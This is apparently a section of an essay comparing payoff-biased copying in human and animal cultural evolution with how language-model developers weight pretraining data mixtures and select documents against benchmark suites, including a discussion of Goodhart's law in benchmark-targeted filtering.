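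Schlag proved that a rule passes the test only if people change actions solely by imitation and the net flow between any two actions is proportional to the payoff difference. Several rules meet these conditions. In one, the chance of switching depends only on the other person's payoff. In another, it depends only on one's own, so dissatisfied people switch more often. The table applies these rules to the same example.

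| Rule | Safe to risky | Risky to safe | Net flow to the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone who did better | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Copy in proportion to the difference (proportional imitation) | 0.27 | 0.22 | +0.05 |
| Copy in proportion to the other's payoff (proportional observation) | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Copy in proportion to one's own dissatisfaction (proportional reservation) | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

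Schlag recommends proportional imitation because it achieves the same gain with the fewest changes of action. In a large population, each of the three successful rules leads on average to

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *π̄*)/(*ω* − *α*)

where *p*ᵢ is the share using action *i*, *π*ᵢ is its average payoff and *π̄* is the average payoff across the population. An action gains users if it pays more than the average. This is a version of the replicator dynamic, a standard equation of evolutionary game theory. With only two actions, it is Boyd and Richerson's equation again, and *B* is the payoff difference divided by the range.

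The advice changes when people can observe two others. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that they must then sometimes copy the second most successful.

### What copying by payoff gains

Payoff-biased copying helps most when people cannot work out the answer alone. *Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* (2021) measures the benefit in a simulation of 10,000 individuals, who each choose between two behaviors. Only one behavior suits the environment, which switches from time to time. Each individual gets a noisy clue about the environment, sees what some members of the previous generation did, and may also see how well they fared. The relative gain in average fitness from payoff information rose by about 0.33 when the clue's reliability fell from 54% to 50.4%, which is close to chance. The gain was also about 0.09 larger when the environment switched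 in one generation out of ten instead of one in a hundred.

Fast change makes payoffs more informative because it keeps the population mixed. A learner can compare two behaviors only if both occur among the people she observes. In the best rule, the weight on the payoff difference is proportional to *j*(*n* − *j*), where *j* of the *n* people observed follow the first behavior. With ten people, this product is 25 for an even split, 9 for a nine-to-one split, and 0 if everyone behaves the same way. Learners are therefore less likely to adopt a rare improvement than a common one, even when they have seen its higher payoff.

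Payoff-biased copying helps most in situations like choosing a data mixture, where developers learn more from test runs than from reading the corpus. They also need the mixtures to vary, because they could not measure the effect of code if every proxy model in a swarm trained on the same share of it.

### Evidence from people and animals

One of the most detailed tests of payoff-biased copying in people began with stone arrowheads made in the Great Basin of the western United States around 300–600 AD. The dimensions of the points tend to vary together in central Nevada and more independently in eastern California. For example, the correlation between base width and weight is 0.80 in Nevada and 0.14 in California. The archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens suggested that Nevadans had copied the whole design of one successful hunter, while Californians had adjusted each dimension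 by trial and error.

Mesoudi and O'Brien (2008), in *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I*, reproduced both kinds of learning in a computer game. Participants chose the length, width, thickness, shape and color of a virtual arrowhead, then took it on virtual hunts, where it scored up to 1,000 calories. Each of the three dimensions had two good values, one earning full marks and the other two thirds, which made eight good designs of unequal quality. Color did not affect the score. Participants began by copying a design from a list of earlier players that showed how successful each had been. They then experimented alone, and could copy one another only toward the end. The features of the arrowheads correlated more strongly during the copying phases than during the solitary phase, as the hypothesis predicted.

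Copying also raised scores. People learning alone usually changed one feature at a time in small steps and kept the changes that helped. Their average score leveled off at around 750 to 800 because many settled on a good design that was not the best. People who could see their groupmates' scores and designs jumped to the better designs. When Mesoudi gave each dimension only one good value in another version of the game, small steps always led to the best design and the advantage of copying disappeared.

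In *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies*, Mesoudi (2011) let participants choose on every hunt whether to work alone or to copy the most successful player, a random player, the most popular design or the average design. They worked alone on 78% of hunts, copied the most successful player on 19%, and used each of the other options on about 1%. Mesoudi calls payoff-biased learning "adaptive but underused" in the paper's title. When participants copied, they clearly preferred to copy the most successful player, though the game made this easy by displaying everyone's scores.

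Success is harder to see outside the laboratory. In *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) gave a group of 25 wild capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica a fruit with a hard husk and stinging hairs, which most of them had never learned to open. Over 75 days, the researchers recorded seven techniques on 1,441 fruits. Splitting the seam with the canine teeth opened the fruit in 88.5% of attempts and took 71 seconds on average. Chewing a hole worked in 65.5% of attempts and took more than five minutes. An immigrant male introduced the canine technique, which became the most common in the group, although some young monkeys never used it, probably because their mouths were too small.

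Barrett and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each monkey's choice depends partly on its own past results and partly on what it has recently seen others do. Social information received an average weight of only 0.14. Within the social part, how quickly a technique opened the fruit had the largest effect, and the monkeys slightly preferred rare techniques. The estimate of the payoff effect is imprecise (1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.84). Older monkeys were also better at opening fruit and were copied more, so it is hard to tell whether the others were responding to the technique or to its user's age.

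For *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* (2021), Canteloup, Cera and colleagues gave peanuts in their shells to two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. The monkeys cracked them by hand, with the mouth from the side, or with the mouth from the top. In the larger group, 25 monkeys opened 2,104 peanuts and failed with another 1,401. Successful side-cracking accounted for 46.8% of these attempts, compared with 8.1% for cracking from the top and 5.1% for cracking by hand. These figures reflect both how often the monkeys used a method and how often it worked. Among models with a single copying rule, payoff bias fitted the monkeys' choices best, followed by a preference for copying high-ranking individuals. A model that combined all the rules fitted better still, and a model with no copying fitted worst. The smaller group opened only 45 peanuts, so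 nearly all the evidence comes from one group.

The most direct test of Schlag's rules is *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees* (Vale, Flynn and colleagues, 2017), which studied 90 children aged four and five and 69 captive chimpanzees. Participants could exchange tokens for rewards. A good token earned a child four sparkly stickers and a chimpanzee four pieces of apple, while a poor one earned a plain sticker or a piece of carrot. In the main experiment, participants first learned the value of one token and then watched a trained companion exchange another. The children seemed to compare the two rewards, as in proportional imitation. The chimpanzees relied on their own experience and were more open to the new token when their own had earned a poor reward, as in proportional reservation. In a second experiment without a trained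 companion, the children appeared to respond only to the reward others received.

The evidence for these differences is weak. A statistical model based on Schlag's rules predicted the children's choices about as well as a model that ignored rewards, and it did no better for the chimpanzees. Children who had watched a companion chose the rewarding new token only a little more often than children tested alone, and the difference was uncertain. The experiment provides a way to tell Schlag's rules apart, but which one either species uses remains largely unclear.

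Payoff bias may matter less when people decide how to treat one another. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports that, in an online cooperation game, players' contributions fitted payoff bias better than prestige bias or conformity. But the effect was small, and players' general willingness to cooperate explained more of what they did.

People and some animals use payoffs to decide what to copy, but they also rely heavily on their own results. In the two monkey studies, the payoff depended on the technique, so the bias was direct. The evidence that animals also choose whom to copy based on a model's general success is more mixed. The review *Do non-human animals copy successful and prestigious models?* finds several studies that meet its criteria for this ability and several others that cast doubt on it.

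### The same arithmetic

A developer can also change a mixture in small steps. The simplest way is to give each domain a reward *r*ᵢ, multiply its weight by exp(*ηr*ᵢ), and divide all the weights by their total so that they still add up to one:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ exp(*ηr*ᵢ) / [*h*₁ exp(*ηr*₁) + *h*₂ exp(*ηr*₂) + … + *h*ₘ exp(*ηr*ₘ)]

The number *η* sets the size of the steps. Computer scientists call this a multiplicative weights update.

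With two domains, it reduces to the copying recursion. Let *p* be the weight of code and 1 − *p* the weight of stories. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential for stories, and write 1 + *s* for exp(*η*(*r*_code − *r*_stories)). The new weight of code is then

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*) / [*p*(1 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*)

This is the equation for a population in which newcomers copy people in proportion to their payoffs. A domain's weight corresponds to the share of people who follow a practice, and exp(*ηr*ᵢ) to the payoff of following it. A 10% payoff advantage corresponds to *η*(*r*_code − *r*_stories) of about 0.095, since exp(0.095) ≈ 1.1. The match also holds for more than two domains. Multiplying a zero weight leaves it at zero, just as a practice that nobody follows can't return when newcomers only copy others.

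If the rewards stayed the same, both processes would converge on a single option, and the share of code would follow the table above until the mixture contained almost nothing else. In practice, diminishing returns lower the reward for a domain as its share grows. In the earlier example with a coding task and a story task, let the reward for a domain be the rate at which the average predicted score improves as the domain's share increases. Starting from an even split with *η* = 5, the update raises the share of code to 63%, 70%, 73% and 75% in the first four rounds. It slows down as the two rewards approach each other and stops at 80%, the same mixture we got by solving the equation directly. The equivalent in a human population is a practice that becomes less rewarding as more people take it up.

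Other models of payoff bias allow practices to coexist for a different reason. Hong's *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution* models newcomers who weigh the number of people following each of two practices against the practices' payoffs, *b*₁ and *b*₂. If newcomers observe enough people, the first practice settles at a share of *b*₁/(*b*₁ + *b*₂), so payoffs of 3 and 2 lead to a lasting 60–40 split. This result comes from the way Hong combines the two kinds of information, and the multiplicative update does not produce it. The formal match is therefore with only one common model of payoff-biased copying.

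Olmix finds its weights in a single calculation, but the same formula can appear there too. Its solver adds a penalty for moving away from the natural distribution. If that penalty is relative entropy, a common measure of how far one set of shares is from another, then calculus shows that the best weights satisfy

*h*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ exp(*ηr*ᵢ)/*Z*

as long as no cap applies. Here *q*ᵢ is the natural share of domain *i*, *r*ᵢ is the rate at which more of it would improve the predicted score, measured at the final mixture, and *Z* makes the weights add up to one. A weaker penalty means a larger *η*. The final mixture is what one round of payoff-biased copying would produce from the natural distribution, if everyone knew in advance what each practice would pay afterward.

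DoReMi, which compares a proxy with a reference model, uses the same multiplicative update as payoff-biased copying. However, its reward for a domain is how far the proxy lags behind the reference on that domain. A domain gains weight because the model is doing badly on it, so the signal is closer to the opposite of success.

DoReMi shows that the shared arithmetic alone does not make a process payoff-biased copying. Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood and divides by the total, and the replicator dynamic describes the spread of genes as well as customs. Payoff-biased copying is defined by where the payoffs come from and who copies what from whom, and reweighting differs from it in both respects.

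### Whose success counts

In payoff-biased copying, people copy someone who has already done well, as when a tennis player buys the same racket as a champion. A developer optimizing a data mixture judges it by the benchmark scores of a model trained on it, regardless of how successful the writers of the texts are. A programming tutorial by an unemployed beginner is as valuable as one by a famous engineer if both improve the model's scores equally.

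A learner benefits from another's observed success at one point in the process, when the large model trains on a mixture chosen using the proxies' scores. The proxies are like people with known results, and the mixture is like the practice they followed. Developers rarely copy the best proxy's mixture, though, because the mixing law often favors weights that no proxy has tried. *Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* describes a similar use of payoffs, in which learners treat other people's results as data about behaviors and not as a reason to follow particular people. The large model takes nothing else from the proxies, since it starts with its own untrained parameters. As a relation between models, the procedure is therefore close to direct bias toward a mixture.

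The number of learners also differs. In Boyd and Richerson's models, *p* is the share of people who follow a practice, and it changes as many people make their own choices, without anyone calculating *p*′. In a training mixture, *p* is a share of the text used to train one model, and one developer sets it deliberately. This affects which rules make sense. Schlag's person switches cautiously because she has seen only one result and will soon forget it. A developer with 75 proxy runs keeps all the scores and can average out some of the luck before deciding.

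Developers also test a mixture before adopting it, whereas people often copy a practice first and find out afterward whether it suits them. Many of the capuchins tried the canine technique and then settled on whichever technique worked best for them. Rendell and colleagues describe a strategy called critical social learning, in which individuals copy first and turn to trial and error if the copied behavior disappoints. It does better than copying alone, and usually better than trial and error alone. They also describe a computer tournament in which copying succeeded under far more conditions than theorists had expected, partly because the simulated individuals could quickly drop a copied behavior that turned out badly. Developers try whole mixtures on proxies, where a bad one does little harm, before committing to one. A developer who finds a problem after weeks of pretraining can adjust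 later training or choose a different mixture for the next model, but can't take the text back out of the current one.

### The closest human counterpart

Reweighting resembles trial-and-error learning as well as copying, since the score is the learner's own. The solitary players in the arrowhead game adjusted a few numbers, looked at their score and kept what worked. Developers do much the same with mixture weights, although they test many combinations at once and use a formula to choose among them. But mixture weights control how much the model learns from different groups of writers. A solitary player who changes the width of an arrowhead doesn't take on anyone else's habits, whereas raising the weight of science pages makes the model imitate scientists more often.

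A learner can also combine the two by learning from experience whom to learn from. Heyes (2016), in *Who Knows?*, gives the example of a monkey that has recently gained more from watching females than from watching males, and so turns its attention to females. The monkey only needs to register its own gains from watching the females, not judge how successful they are. This is close to reweighting, where a source gains influence because learning from it has improved the learner's results.

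Heyes argues that most copying in animals, and much of it in people, works through simple associations of this kind, and that scientists mistake the resulting patterns for rules that the animals follow. One of her examples is a group of frog-eating bats that had learned to find food near a certain sound. Some of them later found food there only half the time, while a companion was feeding near a second sound. These bats switched to the second sound, and bats whose first sound still always led to food did not. Both groups had learned about the second sound, since they were equally likely to approach it when the researchers played it alone. The dissatisfied bats switched because the first sound had lost some of its appeal, which can look like a rule to copy others when dissatisfied.

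Heyes contrasts this with strategies she calls metacognitive, which she thinks only humans use. People using them have an explicit belief about who knows best, which they can put into words and have usually learned from others. An example is the rule that someone unsure how to build a boat should copy the builder with the largest fleet. Such rules can draw on many people's experience over a long time, whereas an association reflects only one individual's recent rewards.

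Choosing a training mixture has features of both. The scores are direct evidence of what has helped, as with the monkey. But the developers state their conclusions as explicit weights, publish them, and pass on rules of thumb such as how many times a model may see the same text. Some start their search from a mixture that already worked for someone else. The model itself has no such beliefs and chooses nothing. It imitates the text it is given, like a pupil whose school tries several reading lists on small classes and uses the exam results to choose a list for everyone else.

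This makes learning whom to learn from the closest counterpart to reweighting. Payoff-biased copying of practices is a partial match, and trial and error describes only the search. The distinction between copying practices and trial and error may matter less than it seems. Heyes points to evidence that the brain processes information from other people and from personal experience with the same computations, based on the difference between expected and actual results. How much else is learned along with whatever earned the reward matters more for a model's expressed values.

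### Whole domains and single documents

Reweighting a coarse domain also amplifies many traits that don't improve the scores. When a developer doubles the weight of science pages, every science page in the pool becomes twice as likely to enter training. Suppose one page in ten accounts for the whole improvement in the scores. The other nine gain just as much influence, along with their style, subjects and opinions. This is indirect bias, with a group of texts in place of a successful person, and traits can hitchhike on whatever improves the scores.

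Models of cultural evolution suggest why learners accept this. *Model 4* points out that copying everything about a successful person may be easier than working out which traits made that person successful. Developers face a similar trade-off, because finer domains let them separate useful text from the rest but take more training runs to test. By Olmix's rule of thumb, going from 24 domains to 64 raises the number of proxy runs from 75 to 195. The web text for Olmo 3 contained about three billion documents, so testing a separate weight for each one this way would take billions of runs.

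Developers who select individual documents therefore need another source of evidence, and whether the bias is direct depends on which evidence they use. The developers of Olmo 3 favored pages that an automatic classifier rated highly. The classifier rates a page before any model has trained on it, so a highly rated page gains weight whether or not it improves test scores, much as a person may gain imitators by looking successful. Selecting pages by these ratings removes weak pages from a strong domain, but the bias is still indirect.

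A method that measured each document's effect on the scores would come closer to direct bias. DoGE already estimates such effects for whole domains. Applied to documents, the same approach would let a useful tutorial gain weight without the rest of its website. But if the tutorial explained fractions clearly and recommended a tax policy in passing, the explanation would raise the weight of the whole tutorial, and the model would train more on the recommendation too.

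## Choosing the score, and what it rewards

Within the caps, the score that developers try to improve determines the data mixture. In the made-up example with code and stories, adding one story task cut the best share of code from 80% to 33%. Real suites contain dozens of tasks, and developers assemble them to guide many decisions about a model, not only the mixture.

### What developers can measure

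One possible score is a model's average loss on text held out of training. Developers can't compare mixtures by the loss on the training text, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out. They need the same held-out text for every mixture, and that text is itself a mixture. If 60% of it is news, a model that predicts news well scores well, so the choice of held-out text does much to determine which training mixture scores best. The loss also covers every token, so predicting cookie notices and spelling mistakes improves a model's score.

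Bits-per-byte on a benchmark suite is measured only on the answers to questions that somebody wrote for a purpose. This brings the score closer to what developers want from the model, but the suite covers a much narrower range of material than a large sample of text.

Developers can also use benchmarks indirectly, by selecting text on which a model's loss predicts how good the model is. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) ranked six models from the Llama 1 and Llama 2 families by their average score on 12 benchmarks, then measured each model's loss on 900,000 web documents. A document's score is the share of the 15 possible model pairs in which the model with the higher benchmark average also has the lower loss on that document. They trained a simple classifier to recognize high-scoring documents and kept the top 10% of a large web corpus. A one-billion-parameter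 model trained on 30 billion tokens from this selection averaged 33.4% on seven tasks, while the same model trained on 300 billion randomly chosen tokens averaged 31.3%.

In the selected text, Wikipedia's share rose from 0.36% to 3.12%, as most people would expect from a good filter. But the share of one fan fiction site also rose, from 0.12% to 0.74%, and that of one erotica site rose from 0.06% to 0.45%. "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" were among the words that counted most heavily against a page. Shum and colleagues had not set out to add erotica or to remove pages about the pandemic, but the score they chose had these effects.

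Finally, developers can look for text that resembles the benchmark questions, as the BETR method discussed below does. They can judge the text without first training a proxy on it, but they don't learn whether it helps a model pass the test.

### Inside a benchmark suite

Chen and colleagues give the size of the Olmix suite as 52 tasks, but the ones they list add up to 51, in these proportions:

| Group | Tasks | Share of the average |
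|---|---|---|
| Programming | 19 | 37% |
| Competition mathematics | 7 | 14% |
| Exam questions from MMLU | 4 | 8% |
| Other question answering and language tasks | 21 | 41% |

The number of tasks in each group depends partly on how versions and subjects are counted. MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, makes up 18 of the 51 tasks because it counts once in its original form and 17 more times in versions for other programming languages, from Bash to TypeScript. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to world religions, counts only four times, because Chen and colleagues average its subjects within four broad categories. A group of web pages that helped with basic programming could therefore improve 18 tasks, while one that helped with every humanities subject would improve only one.

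The average also gives more influence to tasks whose scores can change a lot. Lowering one task's score by 0.2 bits-per-byte improves the average as much as lowering ten tasks' scores by 0.02 each, so the solver treats the two as equal even if nobody has decided that they matter equally.

The remaining 21 tasks include elementary science questions, trivia, reading comprehension, medical exam questions, common sense about physical objects, and basic skills such as arithmetic and handling strings of characters. All 51 tasks have a reference answer, which bits-per-byte requires. No task requires the model to advise someone, present a political dispute fairly, or tell a person something unwelcome.

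The gaps begin with how developers pick the tests. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues prioritized science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. They looked for tests that give a usable signal on small models and removed some that were too noisy to guide decisions. These criteria are sensible, but they favor short questions with settled answers. A test of tact or fairness would be unlikely to meet them, since people disagree about the right answer and small models can barely hold a conversation.

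The four held-out benchmarks for Olmo 3 cover programming, mathematics, harder exam questions and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. A good result on them is no evidence about the subjects that neither they nor the suite covers.

Ettinger and colleagues also show how developers could count tests differently. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 models made elsewhere and grouped tests that ranked those models in a similar order. After some manual adjustments, they had six clusters, two involving code. Averaging over the clusters would give code a third of the total, slightly less than its 37% in the average over tasks. But the 18 versions of MBPP would no longer count as 18 separate tasks, and a mixture chosen on the cluster average would probably differ, even with the same questions.

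### Moral questions in the average

Some MMLU questions ask for moral judgments. In the usual grouping, MMLU's humanities category has 13 subjects, including moral disputes and moral scenarios. Chen and colleagues don't name the subjects in their humanities task, but it also has 13, so it almost certainly includes both.

Each moral-scenarios question gives two short first-person stories and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. An answer might be "Wrong, Not wrong". A mixture that makes the expected verdict more probable scores better, so the suite rewards these judgments directly. The moral-disputes questions are more like an ethics exam. Many ask what a particular philosopher argued, which a model can know without agreeing.

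The score gives moral judgment very little weight. If all 13 subjects count equally within the humanities task, the two moral subjects make up 2/13 of one task in 51, or 0.3% of the average. If every question counts equally, their share is about 0.5%, because the moral scenarios subject has more questions than most. Either way, the solver would accept a large loss in moral judgment for a small improvement in programming.

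Social IQA, which tests common sense about social situations, has more influence because it counts as a full task, or 2% of the average. Its questions cover, for example, why a person in a short story acted as they did or how they will feel afterward. A model does well by expecting people to react in the ways the question writers thought normal. That is mostly knowledge about people, but it includes norms about gratitude, blame and good manners.

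How these items affect the model also depends on the type of score. Bits-per-byte rewards the right answer to a moral question, whereas a method that looks for text resembling the question rewards text on the same subject. A page that argues for the opposite verdict may resemble the question just as closely. One of BETR's target benchmarks is BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Pages that resemble BBQ questions mention people of different social groups and ask who did something, and some of those pages may well be full of the stereotypes that BBQ penalizes.

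### Which topics gain and lose

The effect on whole topics is much larger than the effect of a few moral questions. Chen and colleagues published the token counts for all 64 domains and two of their final mixtures for a run of one trillion tokens, one computed from scratch and one that reused most of the old weights. The table adds up each topic's share across web pages and science PDFs.

| Topic | Tokens available | Natural distribution | Computed from scratch | Old weights reused |
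|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 650 billion | 10.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Religion | 303 billion | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Literature | 397 billion | 6.3% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Social life (web only) | 219 billion | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Science, mathematics and technology | 851 billion | 13.6% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Code files | 137 billion | 2.2% | 18.7% | 27.7% |

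Politics is the largest of the 24 web topics. A trillion tokens drawn from the natural distribution would include about 104 billion tokens of political text, while the mixture computed from scratch includes 36 billion. Religion and social life lose about half their shares or more in both mixtures.

Part of this loss comes from making room for code and mathematics, which shrinks web text as a whole from 79.9% of the mixture to 53.1% or 33.6%. Comparing topics within the web text separates this effect from the change specific to politics and religion.

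| Share of the web text | Natural distribution | Computed from scratch | Old weights reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Religion | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Literature | 7.3% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Social life | 4.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Science, mathematics and technology | 8.5% | 14.5% | 26.4% |

Politics and religion also lose share to other web pages, while literature gains a little and science gains a lot. The tasks in the suite may explain this. Trivia questions often involve books and authors, and one of the language tasks uses passages from novels. Political pages might help with some exam questions in the social sciences, which count as a single task. Politics makes up a large share of the web, but that affects its weight only through the small penalty for leaving the natural distribution.

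Science web pages rise from 6.8% of the whole mixture to 7.7% or 8.9%, while science PDFs fall from 6.8% to 3.0% or 1.5%. Apparently, web pages about science raise scores on these tests more than academic papers do.

The mixture with reused weights does the reverse for politics. Political web pages fall from 9.8% to 1.2% of the mixture, and political PDFs rise from 0.6% to 3.9%. The total share of politics falls by half, and what remains is mostly a different kind of political writing, with about three quarters of it coming from PDFs, compared with 6% under the natural distribution.

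That change doesn't mean much, though, because the mixture computed from scratch cuts political PDFs to 0.2%. The two mixtures differ even more on PDFs about transportation. One gives them 0.2%, less than their natural share, and the other gives them 6.9%, exactly their cap. Yet the two mixtures have almost the same average score. The score firmly determines some weights, such as the large share of mathematical web pages, but barely constrains others, so a model may get a great deal of one kind of text or hardly any, for no reason that matters to the developers.

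Test results for finished models show a similar pattern of gains and losses. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with Olmo 2, the institute's previous family of models. At 32 billion parameters, the average score rose from 20.5 to 39.7 for code and from 53.9 to 61.9 for mathematics. The score on trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* fell from 79.1 to 75.3, and on MMLU's humanities subjects from 79.7 to 78.3. At seven billion parameters, the *Jeopardy!* score fell from 70.8 to 60.4. The developers changed many other things between the two families, including a later training stage heavy in mathematics and code, so the mixture can't explain all of these changes. Still, the gains came in the areas the developers had targeted, and some of them involved a trade-off with trivia.

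### Matching text to the tests

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) takes the pursuit of benchmark scores close to its limit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* starts from the observation that developers already tune their data by checking benchmark results, often without treating the benchmarks as a target. The paper uses BETR to test what happens when developers target benchmarks openly and thoroughly.

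The method scores individual documents. It starts with a random sample of ten million web documents, less than 0.1% of the corpus, and more than 14,000 example questions and answers from the target benchmarks. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The method then ranks the ten million documents by their closeness to each benchmark example, and a document's score is its best rank for any example. A page that ranks third for one chemistry question and near the bottom for everything else therefore scores better than a page that ranks five-thousandth for every question.

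The researchers then train a small, fast classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest, run it over the full corpus, and keep the highest-rated 10% of the tokens. Models trained on text selected for a close match to a single example averaged 62.2% on the target benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for models trained on text selected for high average closeness to all the examples.

They tried two sets of targets. The first has ten benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare training data, including MMLU, two sets of school science questions, a trivia test, and tests of common sense and language understanding. The second has 39 other benchmarks, of which 15 test mathematics, logic and similar skills. The rest range from reading comprehension to choosing the moral of a fable.

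To compare methods, the researchers trained more than 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on one billion to 152 billion tokens, selected in several ways from two web corpora. They fitted curves that predict benchmark accuracy from the amount of computation, and used them to estimate how much computation each method needs to reach the same accuracy. When BETR targeted the ten standard benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of the best existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less computation, and that of unfiltered text with 4.7 times less.

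The gain varied greatly between tests. On one corpus, it was 10.4 times for easy school science questions but only 1.8 times for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when a limited number of pages contain what a test requires. For example, only some pages have facts about photosynthesis, while almost any page gives practice with pronouns.

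The filter's gain comes from matching the subject and style of the tests, not from finding pages with leaked test questions and answers. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions as targets wherever they could, and in one corpus they removed passages that overlapped with the test questions. Neither precaution made much difference. Targeting the test questions gave 62.4%, and targeting the training questions gave 62.3%.

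The choice of target benchmark can substantially change a model's scores. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers aimed at each of the ten benchmarks in turn, and each model came first, or tied for first, on its own benchmark. The model aimed at WinoGrande scored 72.2% on it, compared with 68.4% for unfiltered text, but its trivia score fell from 33.7% to 21.7%. The model aimed at trivia scored 48.8% there and dropped to 65.7% on WinoGrande. Both models learned from the same web corpus with the same method and differed only in their target.

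### When the measure becomes the target

The researchers then tested larger models, with about seven billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on both sets of benchmarks. The table shows the averages for one of the two corpora. The existing filter, a classifier from the earlier DCLM project, favors pages that resemble clear explanations and answers to instructions.

| Text selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
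|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| Existing filter (DCLM) | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The model whose training data was selected for the ten standard benchmarks did best on them by a clear margin. On the other 39, which had not guided the selection, it came third, level with a model trained on unfiltered text. It also came third on the second corpus, scoring 48.5 against 50.6 and 50.4 for the top two, but there it stayed well ahead of the model trained on unfiltered text, which scored 45.0.

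*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* presents this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The ten standard benchmarks were a reasonable sign of general ability until developers selected text to raise the scores, which then rose more than general ability did. Averaged equally over all 49 benchmarks, the model trained on data selected for the ten scores 48.8 and the model trained on unfiltered data scores 48.1, a gain of 0.7 points. On the ten alone, the gain is 3.2 points.

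The averages don't show where the loss occurred. On the first corpus, the model aimed at the ten standard benchmarks was slightly better than the unfiltered one at reading comprehension, world knowledge and common sense, and clearly better at language understanding. It was worse at symbolic problem solving, scoring 20.8 against 22.5. None of the ten benchmarks is mainly a test of mathematics, so pages with worked calculations were unlikely to rank highly.

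Aiming at many benchmarks largely avoided the problem. The model aimed at the 39 benchmarks did about as well as the existing filter on the ten it had not targeted, and slightly better on the second corpus (66.6 against 65.9). Its lead on the 39 is less informative, because the researchers used all available examples as targets, including the test questions. Variety seems to matter. Performance on the ten hardly changed with one to five target benchmarks, then kept rising as the number increased to 39.

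Even a set of 39 benchmarks leaves gaps. Few of them would favor a page about how to open a stuck jar, for example. On both corpora, the model optimized for the 39 did worse than the unfiltered model on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, and on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. It needed about twice as much computation or more to match the unfiltered model's accuracy on PIQA.

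It is less certain how far this applies to mixtures of whole domains. BETR chooses among billions of documents, so it has far more freedom to fit a test than a solver with 64 weights. Olmix also has its penalty and caps, and Olmo 3's suite covers mathematics and code. The BETR researchers argue that ordinary tuning is already heading in the same direction and that BETR only gets there faster, but their results support this only in part. The developers of the DCLM filter tried many candidates and kept what did best on benchmarks, yet their filter did nearly as well on the 39 other tests as BETR did when aimed at those tests. Mild tuning against a decent suite can evidently improve a model in general, whereas the reversal came with a much more powerful method and a narrower target.

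The researchers also didn't check whether the differences persist after post-training, and they used only English text without code. Their tests were designed to measure abilities, not expressed values.

The benchmark scores were a poor guide to which text produced them. BETR aimed at the 39 tests and the DCLM filter agreed on only 32% of their selected documents, yet the resulting models performed almost identically on both sets of tests. As with the PDFs about transportation, two developers can get the same scores from quite different text. The two versions of BETR agreed on more, 47%, but produced models with different strengths.

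### Do benchmarks encode what people want?

Developers have a good reply to worries about their scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that benchmarks capture human judgments about which tasks are useful, so aiming at many of them should select text that is valuable in general. People wrote the questions, other people decided that the tests were worth using, and a model that can solve mathematics problems, write working programs and answer medical questions is useful to many people. The alternatives also involve judgments. A natural distribution reflects what people happened to put on the web, where ease of publishing and the hope of advertising income matter more than usefulness.

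The results for the 39 benchmarks support part of this reply. Text chosen using this broad set of tests also helped on ten tests outside it, which would be surprising if benchmarks had nothing general in common. But all 49 tests have answers that a program can score. The experiment shows that skill transfers from some tests of this kind to others, but not that the same text makes the model better at comforting someone or summarizing an argument it has reason to reject.

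The judgments behind a suite are also narrower than "human judgments" suggests. Researchers wrote many of these benchmarks to study a particular weakness of language models, and others adopted them because they took little compute to run and showed clear differences between models. Nobody asked whether basic programming problems should count 18 times as much as the humanities, because people set up the suite to compare models. Its weights became priorities only when a solver began to optimize the average.

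People who learn from others have a similar problem when they can't see success directly. Suppose a woman in a fishing village wants to learn from the best captain. The crews land their catches before dawn, so she sees only the boats. A captain with a large boat has probably had many good years, so copying the owner of the largest one is a reasonable rule. It is less reliable than copying the captain with the biggest catch, because some captains inherited their boats or went into debt for them. It becomes even less reliable if apprentices are valuable and captains start buying large boats to attract them.

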